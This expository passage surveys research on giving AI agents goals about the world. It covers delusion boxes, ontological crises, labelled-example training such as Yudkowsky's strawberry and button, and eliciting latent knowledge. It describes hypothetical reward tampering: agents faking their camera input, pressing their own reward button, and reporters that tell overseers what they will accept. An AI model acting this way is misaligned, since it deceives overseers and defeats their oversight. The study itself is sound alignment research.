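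The model has internal states, such as the number of paperclips in a tray, and the agent may never observe them. The history usually leaves several possibilities open, so the agent takes an average:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z)

Here z is one possible sequence of the model's internal states from the first step to the latest, and the sum runs over all such sequences. P(z | h, q₀) is the probability that the model went through z, given the actions and observations in h. The utility that the designer's rule gives to h and z together is u(h, z). The utility of the history as a whole is u(h), which the agent uses to plan in the ordinary way.

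Suppose the machine with the wire press runs the press once while a cloth covers its camera. Its model gives a probability of 0.9 to ten paperclips in the tray and 0.1 to none, so u(h) = 9, although the camera has recorded no paperclips. Now suppose the machine hangs up the photograph instead. Its history contains a picture of a hundred paperclips and the action of hanging the photograph. Under the model, the photograph accounts for the picture and the tray is empty, so u(h) = 0. The utility therefore has to depend on the machine's actions as well as its observations, because the machine could not tell from the picture alone whether the tray was full.

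### An agent that declines to fake its observations

Hibbard's first example is a world of three variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. At every step r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is the "xor" of the previous r and v, which means that it is true if exactly one of them was true. There is also a 1 per cent chance at each step that s comes out the opposite way. Written in terms of s alone, the rule is:

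s(t) = s(t−2) xor s(t−3), flipped with probability 0.01

The agent observes s and v but never r. It has a switch that works as a delusion box. While the switch is on, the agent chooses what its two observations show and can't see s or v. At each step it also guesses true or false. Its utility is 1 if the guess equals r, "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

The designer writes that description before the agent knows anything about its world, so the agent starts with a training period in which a separate utility function makes it learn. With the switch off, its observations repeat every seven steps, apart from the occasional flip. If the agent fakes its observations for a few steps and then stops, the pattern usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the faking. The position in the cycle must therefore be stored outside the observations, and this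 takes at least three true-or-false variables, because two have only four combined states. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried all 1,458 combinations of comparably simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the pattern. He concludes that after enough training the agent is very likely to learn the true model, though an unlucky run of coincidences could still mislead it.

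After training, the description matches r, and the agent gains utility by guessing r correctly. Faked observations add no utility, because the utility function has no term for them, and they deprive the agent of information. With the switch off, the agent can always guess correctly, because r is the value of s it saw one step earlier. With the switch on, it has to extrapolate the pattern from the last values it saw, and it may guess wrong if it misses a flip.

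We can calculate how quickly its guesses get worse. A flip in s changes only some later values of r, and two flips that change the same value cancel out. Of the flips that could occur in seven steps, four would change the final value of r. If k possible flips could change the value being guessed, the guess is right when an even number of them happen, which has probability (1 + 0.98^k)/2.

| Steps with the switch on | Possible flips that matter | Chance that the guess is right |
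|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 7 | 4 | 96% |
| 70 | 40 | 72% |
| 350 | 200 | 51% |

Over 1,000 steps the agent can expect a utility of 1,000 if it keeps watching and about 543 if it turns the switch on and leaves it on, so it leaves the switch off. Another agent in the same world might instead get a utility of 1 whenever its first observation reads "true". Since s is true about half the time, that agent would get about 500 by watching with the switch off and 1,000 by turning the switch on.

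In Hibbard's second example, the target is a variable that the agent does observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent has to guess the next value. An agent that watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and on half of the rest, for an average of 0.875. An agent that fakes its observations averages 0.5. Making the observation agree with the guess doesn't help, because the agent's utility depends on the variable, and the agent learned in training that the variable keeps its value even while the observation shows something else.

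Hibbard proves that an agent able to rewrite its own program won't give itself a utility function that faked observations would satisfy. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or change the program, that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it rewrites itself only for a definite gain. As in Bostrom's 2003 argument, the agent judges each change by its current goal. The proof also covers utility functions that aren't computed from a model, so under the same assumptions an agent that wants observations that look good would keep that goal too.

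### Limits of the examples

Hibbard says that he has two examples and no proof about any broad class of agents. Both examples also favour his conclusion, because the agent earns its utility by guessing correctly and so loses utility as soon as it loses information. A machine that makes paperclips needs information only as far as it helps to make more of them. It would gain nothing by faking its observations, but it might have little reason to keep its camera clean.

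Hibbard points out the extreme case in which nothing in the world happens by chance. An agent with an accurate model can then calculate every later state and no longer needs to observe anything, so the formula gives it no motive either to keep observing or to fake its observations.

Continued learning raises a different difficulty. In the proof for the first example, the agent judges every possible future by the model it learned in training, but Hibbard thinks that real agents should often keep learning after that. His examples don't cover an agent that judges each future by the model it would have learned by then. Such an agent might gain by feeding itself observations that teach it a model that makes its results look better than they are.

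The most serious limit is that the designer has to describe the target before the model exists. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment and can write the utility function directly in terms of it. In an entirely unknown world, nobody could write a model-based utility function. The physical world lies in between. The designer knows that it contains people, businesses and pollutants, and can describe them with text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. Hibbard's example is an agent that gets a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to recognise both John Smith and his health in whatever model it learns.

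The description may match nothing in the model, or several things, in which case the agent either fails or keeps learning to try to find a better match. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work, and he assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist. So he has shown that an agent can have a goal about a hidden part of its model once somebody has picked that part out. His own description picks out r only because the model contains exactly one unobserved variable.

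### When the agent replaces its model

Even a description that works today may stop working when the agent learns more. A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and a better model may have a different one. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

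An agent could avoid such crises by defining its utility over its observations, as AIXI does, because its observations stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about what it changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

His own method is to translate the old utility function into the new ontology. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Such a model gives, for each action, the probabilities of moving from one state to another and, for each state, the probabilities of the possible observations. The method has three steps:

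1. Find a translation that turns each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over the states of the old one, and a second translation that goes the other way.
2. Choose the pair of translations that best lets each model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, lets the old model predict the effect of an action and translates the result back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.
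3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into.

De Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much two predictions differ. It is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search found a translation that matches the new right-hand end to the old one, and the new middle cell to each of the two old middle cells with a probability of about one half. The agent therefore gives the right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

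The right-hand end is easy to translate because the agent sees the same thing there in both models. The translation is less helpful for a goal in the middle. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same numbers would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine whether 0.5 is the right value for the middle cell.

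De Blanc wanted only to open the subject. He calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, the search stopped at different answers on different runs, and he reports the best of ten.

*Natural Latents* (2025) proves theorems about a related case, in which two agents learn models of the same environment but their models may contain different hidden variables. The paper gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its hidden variables are a function of the other's, so that its concepts will translate. The result still holds when a model meets the conditions only approximately. It also applies to scientific concepts that have to survive a change of theory, as in the case of de Blanc's physicist. To rely on the result for paperclips, a designer would have to show that the agent's concept of a paperclip meets the conditions.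 People's ability to talk to each other is encouraging, because it suggests that separate minds often arrive at similar concepts.

### Looking for a paperclip inside a program

De Blanc's models have states that a programmer can list, whereas AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs. A participant in the discussion of Sandberg's essay objected that somebody would have to teach AIXI what a paperclip is in every mathematically possible world, or find a way to single out our world, and that neither seemed feasible.

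Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through this objection with diamonds, which are easier to define than paperclips. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose that one of AIXI's programs perfectly predicts the output of AIXI's webcam. Programmers know what the program's output means, because it has to match the webcam's, but they have no general way to tell which of the program's internal workings, if any, represent carbon. The program might even simulate another universe, in which a very intelligent civilisation predicts the webcam's output. To count diamonds, the utility function would then have to locate that civilisation in the simulation and locate the concept of a diamond in its thoughts.

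The obvious repair is to allow only hypotheses in a form that the programmers understand, but this can fail if their physics is wrong. For example, programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei might restrict the agent to universes made of indivisible atoms. They could then count the diamonds in any universe the agent considers. Eventually, the agent will get experimental results that such atoms can't explain. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows this. The simplest explanation left is a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours.

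A less rigid restriction might work better. Hibbard's agent expresses its model as a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others from one step to the next. Arbital suggests the same kind of model as a toy example, because causes are visible in it. A utility function could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds, which it can't do when the model is an arbitrary program. But a large enough network could simulate some other program, which would hide the diamonds again.

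Even a perfect search would leave the agent with some decisions. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Similarly, an agent would have to decide whether Yudkowsky's molecular squiggles count as paperclips. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model, which also represents them as collections of atoms.

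A reader commenting beneath the article argues that the whole difficulty comes from the choice of example, because diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand. The reader adds that everyone agrees this won't work for anything people really value. An agent that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same learning process to identify programmers under a new theory of physics. This is a good reply to the atoms story, which depends on a definition fixed in advance. The designer would still have to teach the agent the concept, and the reader grants that there is "some real problem" about making agents care about things in the real world.

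All these proposals also assume that the agent has a model to search. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent in the tradition of AIXI that predicts its total future reward directly, without predicting what the environment will do, so a designer who inspected it would find no explicit model of a tray. In the limit the agent chooses the best action, provided that its set of predictors includes a correct account of its own behaviour.

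*General agents contain world models* (2025) reduces this worry. It proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals, its choices alone determine an approximate model of its environment, and it gives an algorithm for recovering that model. The longer the goals take to achieve, the more accurate the model must be. The theorem applies to agents that can take on many different goals, and an agent that only maximises reward may not be one of them. It also assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, so the tray and the picture can't differ. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random. These theorems imply that a very capable agent with many goals will contain information about the tray, but they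 don't identify which part of the model represents a paperclip or give the agent a reason to care about it.

### AIXI with a general utility function

Other theorists have tried to change only AIXI's goal. *Universal agents and utility functions*, by the LessWrong contributor Anja, replaces AIXI's reward with a utility function that scores the complete history of actions and observations.

Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that such a function still covers only what the agent can see and do, so the designer would again have to rule out every way of tampering. Mennen noticed that AIXI's formula already adds up over programs, and that a program together with the agent's actions determines everything that happens in the world, whether or not the agent sees it. So he put the utility function inside that sum. His agent chooses the actions that maximise

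Σ U(q, y) × 2^(−ℓ(q))

where q runs over the programs that fit the agent's history, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and y is the complete sequence of the agent's actions. Suppose that two programs survive, and that the shorter has a probability of 8/9 and the longer 1/9. Both predict that the camera will show ten paperclips after the press runs. In the shorter program there are ten paperclips in the tray, and in the longer one the tray is empty and the picture is a fake. AIXI would treat the two predictions alike. Mennen's agent gives the action a utility of 8/9 × 10 + 1/9 × 0, or about 8.9.

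Mennen concludes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading. That is true if U can determine everything that happens inside any program and score how desirable it is. So his formula needs a definition of "paperclip" that covers every possible world, but doesn't include one.

Anja compared the two designs in *Save the princess a tale of AIXI and utility* and proved that they are equally expressive. If each program has a utility, averaging these utilities, weighted by the programs' probabilities, gives each history a utility, and the agent takes the same actions with either design. A goal about unseen things can therefore be written as a function of the history, as in Hibbard's formula. Anja also proved that an agent with a well-specified utility function won't build a delusion box. However, this proof assumes that the designers have already identified every environment in which an action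 would build one and given that action a utility of zero there, which is most of what a designer would want to know how to do.

One reader raised a deeper objection. If the real world is more complex than any program the agent can consider, all the surviving programs are approximations. They have survived because they predict the agent's observations well, which doesn't guarantee that they are equally good at counting paperclips.

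In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. "Continuous" means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. They prove that a best policy exists for every such function.

The continuity condition is needed because without it an agent may have no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. It would get 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. It should press at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so it has no best policy. A paperclip maximiser could have the same problem if it could always make more paperclips in the end by building another factory first.

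Continuity also rules out a utility function that counts paperclips without limit, because in this setting every continuous utility function has an upper bound. Mennen also assumes a bounded utility, and warns that the sum in his formula might not converge without one. For example, suppose that for every n there is an n-bit program that predicts 2^n paperclips. Each of these programs adds 2^n × 2^(−n) = 1 to the sum, so the sum grows without limit. The theorem therefore does not cover the literal goal of making as many paperclips as possible, though it can cover a goal with a ceiling, or one that gives less and less weight to later paperclips.

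Most of the paper deals with the fact that AIXI's probabilities for its possible next inputs can add up to less than 1, because some of its programs stop after a finite number of steps. Theorists have often treated the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation, and suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent would then assume the worst future that its utility function allows.

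The choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 at each step for a safe action and 2 for a risky one, and each use of the risky action brings a one in two chance that the interaction ends. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the ending counts as death, with no further reward, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the ending counts as ignorance, the agent assumes that the lowest possible reward, 1, continues for ever, and always taking the risk is worth 4/3. So the first agent plays safe and the second takes the risk, although they have the same beliefs and receive the same rewards.

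For a goal about the world, neither reading is obviously right. A maximiser that is about to lose its camera should care how many paperclips the world will contain afterwards, which depends on the factories it leaves behind. Its designer could give each finite history a utility that reflects this, but would again have to work out what each history implies about the world. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem takes the utility function as given, so it applies equally to a machine that counts paperclips in its camera image and to one that estimates how many are in the tray.

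### An agent inside the world it models

Like AIXI, the agents that Mennen and Anja describe are outside the worlds they model, so they too could fail to foresee their own destruction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

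The most direct remedy is to have the agent explain its own actions with the same programs it uses to explain its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and test it on a very simple environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so nobody yet knows how badly it would do in practice. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the agent rescales its predictions at each step so that the probabilities add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any environment without chance. Nobody yet knows whether this extends to environments with chance.

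Researchers at MIRI found a more elaborate remedy in 2015. They gave AIXI and the programs it considers access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can also consult it. This lets the agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain the agent. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer could in principle approximate such an oracle increasingly well over time. Its main weakness is that the agent still needs unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter are less convinced by a proposal from Orseau and Ring that treats the agent as only a string of bits inside the computation that produces its world. The proposal captures every problem of being part of the world, but it assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

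*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the reflective oracle. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and they predict their own actions as well as their inputs. The central assumption is that the true universe is among those the agent considers. If so, the agent's predictions converge on the truth. The paper constructs a set of hypotheses that meets this condition and still contains every computable universe.

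Beliefs of this kind can change an agent's choices. Suppose two copies of an agent must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. An agent that regards its choice as independent of its copy's will therefore betray. But an agent that predicts itself can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, and both then do better than if both had betrayed.

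These agents, like joint AIXI and MIRI's version, still maximise a reward they receive with their inputs. The theorems about them cover what an agent can come to believe about a world that includes it, but don't show how to give the agent a goal about that world.

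## The problem of teaching a goal by labelled examples

Hibbard assumed that a designer could describe a target well enough for the agent to find it in its own model. People seldom teach each other words by describing what they refer to. A child learns what a paperclip is by handling a few, and an engineer could teach a machine similarly, by showing it objects and marking the paperclips. The machine then has to work out what the marked objects have in common, but they share at least two properties, being paperclips and having been marked by somebody.

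### A strawberry, two people and a button

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) illustrates the difficulty using the example of an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person, User1, puts various objects on the pedestal, and another, User2, presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there. Each press labels the scene as an example of the goal. After training, the AI has to supply the object itself.

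A strawberry grows on a farm, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, judges that it is a strawberry and presses the button. The designers want the AI to care about the strawberry, but the label comes from the button press at the end of this chain. Several concepts would therefore separate the labelled scenes about equally well. The concept might be a strawberry, something that makes User2 think of a strawberry, or any series of events that ends with the button being pressed. A realistic plastic strawberry would satisfy the second concept. A small robot that sprouts legs, runs over to the button and presses it would satisfy the third.

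The concepts fit the labels equally well only as long as nothing goes wrong. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while there is a scarf on the pedestal. A concept about strawberries doesn't fit that label, but one that includes the state of the floor does. Concepts from later in the causal chain generally fit better, because a concept about the button covers everything that leads to a press, including both strawberries and User2's accidents. An AI that understands the whole chain and looks only for the best fit will settle on whatever gets the button pressed. Adding a third person with an override button wouldn't solve this, because it would only make the chain longer.

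The problem may not show up in early tests. If an AI knows a lot about fruit but nothing about User2, "strawberry" will be the best-fitting concept it has. Once it learns some psychology, it can switch to a concept that fits better, and by then its designers may have stopped checking.

An AI that has learned the wrong lesson here may still have a goal about the world, because a button is a physical object. It would try to cause button presses, and it could have as much use for resources as a machine whose goal was to get strawberries. Failing to teach the intended goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI's goal will be only about its own input.

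### A thousand labelled cases

Suppose a viewer sits beside the tray and the wire press. During training, 1,000 objects pass through the tray, and she pushes a button for each one she takes to be a paperclip. Ten of her labels are wrong, six because a flat cut-out fools her and four because her hand slips. "Paperclip" therefore fits 990 of the labels, "something she takes for a paperclip" fits 996, and "whatever makes her push the button" fits all 1,000.

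If fit were all that mattered, the last concept would win. But a learner may also prefer simple concepts, and we can express that preference in bits. The learner adds the length of a concept's description to the length of a list of the labels it gets wrong, and chooses the concept with the smallest total. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to pick 10 cases out of 1,000, so a list of ten mistakes takes about 78 bits. The lengths of the descriptions in this table are invented:

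| Concept | Description | Total for 1,000 cases | Total for 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip | 500 bits | 578 bits | 8,570 bits |
| Something she takes for a paperclip | 1,500 bits | 1,535 bits | 5,260 bits |
| Whatever makes her press | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |

With 1,000 cases, the true concept ranks first by a wide margin. With 100,000 cases and the same rate of mistakes, it ranks last, because the list of mistakes gets longer while the descriptions stay the same length. It loses first place at about 18,600 cases. With enough data of the same quality, the learner will therefore end up with the wrong concept.

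Better labels and well-chosen cases both help. If a colleague checks the viewer's work and only one label in 1,000 is still wrong, the true concept takes about 1,640 bits for 100,000 cases and is again the preferred hypothesis. Somebody who knows which objects are cut-outs can label them correctly, and each of those labels is evidence against "something she takes for a paperclip". But no label can be evidence against the button as the goal, because every label, right or wrong, is either a press or the absence of one. If the colleague corrects the record afterwards, "whatever ends up in the record" fits every label instead.

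The figures also overstate how much a preference for simple concepts helps. "The button goes down" fits every label and is far shorter than any account of the viewer's habits. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the paperclip only if the designer stops the learner from using the button itself and makes it predict each press from what is in the tray.

### Keeping the goal on the object

Yudkowsky discusses this kind of restriction along with two other remedies. One, which he calls conservatism, is to keep the AI as close as possible to the cases it has seen. If every strawberry in training came from one supermarket, the AI would go to that supermarket and buy the same brand. It would not build a robot with legs, because nothing like that ever led to a button press.

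A conservative AI, which stays close to its training examples, can do little that people haven't already shown it. It also can't be a maximiser, since no training example contains a trillion paperclips. The designer still needs a way to measure closeness, because a plastic strawberry looks very much like the training examples but has a very different history.

An object's history may be a better test of what it is than its physical structure. In an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch. They think it may be unclear whether the resulting pattern of atoms counts as a strawberry. It is much clearer whether somebody picked the fruit from a plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. They would judge the object by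 this history instead of trying to define a strawberry atom by atom.

Another remedy is to have the AI notice that several concepts fit and ask which one people meant. It would have to ask in words, or describe an imaginary case in enough detail for people to judge, because trying things out would mislead it. If it puts a plastic strawberry on the pedestal to see whether plastic counts, User2 will press the button. If it presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, it will get a positive label, which supports the theory that only the button matters. The AI in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument makes the same mistake when it holds a piece of paper in front of its camera. Asking in words avoids this mistake, but people can only answer questions about differences they understand.

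The last remedy is to restrict the concept, either by forbidding any explanation of the labels that passes through User2's mind or the button, or by limiting how complicated the concept may be. Yudkowsky objects that a capable AI may reintroduce the forbidden explanation indirectly. It might define a strawberry by intricate properties of the object's surface that together amount to a model of how User2 will react. This definition formally refers only to the object, but it still fits the labels better than the true one. He doesn't consider the problem hopeless. Designers might, for example, wait until the AI has learned the concept well enough and then prevent the concept from becoming more complicated. He suggests testing such ideas on small models in which the labeller makes regular mistakes and the AI can reach the button.

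### The diamond in the vault

Perfect labels would not be enough either. Christiano and colleagues show this with an AI that runs the machinery of a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep the diamond safe while another lets a thief swap it for a fake, and the videos of both would show a diamond.

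The predictor could hardly have predicted the second video without working out that there would be a fake. The report calls such information, which the system uses but does not reveal, latent knowledge. To extract it, the designers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

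Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model and puts the answer in human terms. If the model records what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. Both reporters get every training question right. When the thief leaves a good enough fake, the translator will answer "no" and the simulator "yes".

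Christiano and colleagues consider this a more fundamental obstacle than the mistaken labels that worry Yudkowsky. They think designers can make mistakes rare or harmless, for example by penalising an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, and by training another AI to point out how that person might be mistaken. They add that if a reporter needs only 10,000 examples to learn to be honest, it can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The viewer at the tray is wrong once in a hundred, which would be far too often.

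They then try to enrich the data. A person could tamper with the camera deliberately and label the result, which would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. It would not catch one that imitates the best-informed human. AI assistants could teach people more, but the predictor may have learned things that nobody can learn by ordinary science at a reasonable cost. So the report turns to penalties intended to make training prefer the translator:

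- **Complexity.** The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary. But if the predictor thinks in terms of atoms or fields, the dictionary entry for "diamond" may be longer than the model of human reasoning.
- **Computing time.** The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. With a large enough predictor, though, even looking up the answer may take longer than imitating a person.
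- **Reliance on the final video.** An honest reporter can answer once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, before there is any video to judge. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, and not yet certain whether it is. A reporter under pressure to answer early may give the first of these as its answer.

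Paul Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can imagine one coherent counterexample, however unlikely, because they want a method that works whatever the AI learns. A penalty that fails this test may still work on every system anyone builds. They also thought it plausible that ordinary training would produce the translator, since translating what it already knows may be the most natural way for a system to answer. Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50 per cent.

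Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned part of this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI itself considers most probable, and they call an AI robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected score however conditions change. They prove two main results about training by feedback:

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI will simulate the evaluator.
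2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable AIs may produce a simulator.

One of their examples is an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the AI may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would think so. The difference matters only when it judges code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

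An AI that is honest but disagrees with one label in a hundred is not robustly capable by the first theorem's definition, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Real training often stops short of a perfect score. The second theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show that simulators are likely. It also assumes indifference, so it would not apply to a training method that favoured honest systems strongly enough. Nobody has yet found a way to build in such a bias that withstands the counterexamples from 2021.

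### Things that exist only in somebody's model

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's without that assumption.

*The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, traces this difficulty to human values. People value trees, cars and other people's happiness, not the patterns of light on their retinas. They infer the things they value from what they see, so the inputs to their values are hidden variables in their world models. Yet they want those things to be real. Someone who hopes that a friend missing for ten years is living happily wants that to be true, even though they may never find out.

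Suppose an AI tries to learn what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. If a genocide is taking place in a remote country but the pictures don't show it, people rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. They rank worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that people object to seeing mass graves in the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would not solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world. Wentworth's example of such an action is genetic engineering, as seen by a premodern thinker.

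It is unclear what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If it goes by what is really there and not by what people believe, which seems the obvious choice, its model of the world contains no ghosts, so nothing in it corresponds to what that person values. If it adopts the person's model instead, it will make bad predictions. De Blanc's agent faced a similar problem when it replaced its own model of physics, but here the two models belong to different minds, and the AI can't read the human one directly.

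In a comment on the essay, Abram Demski, whose earlier posts named the problem, doubts that designers should look for a general rule for matching the models. People have often discovered that something they valued didn't exist, and they have views about how to adjust. He thinks the AI should learn how people want to handle such cases, and that it should consider their beliefs as well as their values. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and its user doesn't, the user has good reason to distrust its plans, even if it perfectly understands what the user wants.

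Paperclips are much easier to teach as a goal than ghosts. Wentworth's example of an easy case is a tree. Trees recur all over the earth, and examining one tells you something about the others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would probably notice them. The same is true of paperclips, which factories make to be alike. An engineer might therefore teach an AI to pursue paperclips well before anyone can teach one to pursue human happiness.

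### What language models know about paperclips

In the strawberry case, the AI starts with no concept of a strawberry and has to build one from the labels. Today's language models have already been trained on text about paperclips, photographs of paperclips and people who cheat at their jobs, and they can explain why a picture of a full tray is not a full tray. An engineer can therefore refer to paperclips by name instead of defining them or showing a thousand examples. This is the optimistic reply to the whole problem, and it is a good reply to the part about how the AI gets the concept.

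How closely these concepts match human ones depends on how researchers measure the match. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined the internal representations of more than 40 language models. They took 1,049 everyday items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments, and used an algorithm to group the items by how similarly each model represented them. The groups agreed with the human categories at about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models did much worse on typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

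The study needed access to the models' internals, so it covered open models of up to 72 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial ones. It also measured how close the internal representation of "robin" is to that of "bird", which is not the same as asking a model which bird is more typical.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract nouns such as "justice" and found that difference to be large. In one experiment, each model freely listed properties and situations for a word, and the researchers sorted these into categories such as sensory experience, emotion and social life. Answers from different groups of people had an estimated correlation of about 0.97. No model got above 0.38, and larger models did no better. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings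 than people did. But when the researchers asked directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour or morality, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can recover the human dimensions of meaning when asked about them, but that when the models generate freely, they don't use those dimensions as people do. Abstract nouns are a hard test, so the result probably understates what the models know about concrete objects such as paperclips. Neither experiment tested whether a model can tell a paperclip from a fake.

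Small mismatches could still matter if the AI is a maximiser. Two concepts of a paperclip may classify every object on a desk the same way but differ on objects that nobody has made yet, and an AI looking for the paperclip that takes the fewest resources to make will search among those. Yudkowsky's molecular squiggles are an extreme example. A model that is poor at judging which birds are typical might be equally poor at judging which paperclips are, although a model that can answer questions about typicality could use its answers to correct itself.

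### Having the concept and being motivated by it

An AI can have an excellent concept of a paperclip without having paperclips as its goal. The machine that hung a photograph in front of its camera correctly predicted that its tray would stay empty. Similarly, a forger knows better than most people what a genuine banknote looks like, and uses that knowledge to make fakes.

The vault report makes this distinction in its rules, which count a case against a method only if the AI understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong. In these cases, the AI can predict what people would say about "diamond" and "still in the room" in almost any situation. It still gives the wrong answer because training has shaped it to give answers that people would accept.

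*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same gap in systems that act. Its examples from deep learning are failures of inner alignment. The designers specified the right goal, but the system competently pursued a different one, so it performed well in training but badly in new situations.

Training on human writing may make the right goal easier to learn, because it gives the system a ready-made concept of a paperclip. In the example with the tray, the description of a paperclip took 500 bits. A system that already has the concept might need only a few bits to refer to it, and a preference for simplicity would then favour the right goal much more strongly. But the same training also gives the system a concept of what people will believe and approve of. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse the predictor's knowledge of human behaviour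 in the same way. Training on language has therefore shortened the descriptions of both the right goal and its main rival, and nobody has shown which it has shortened more.

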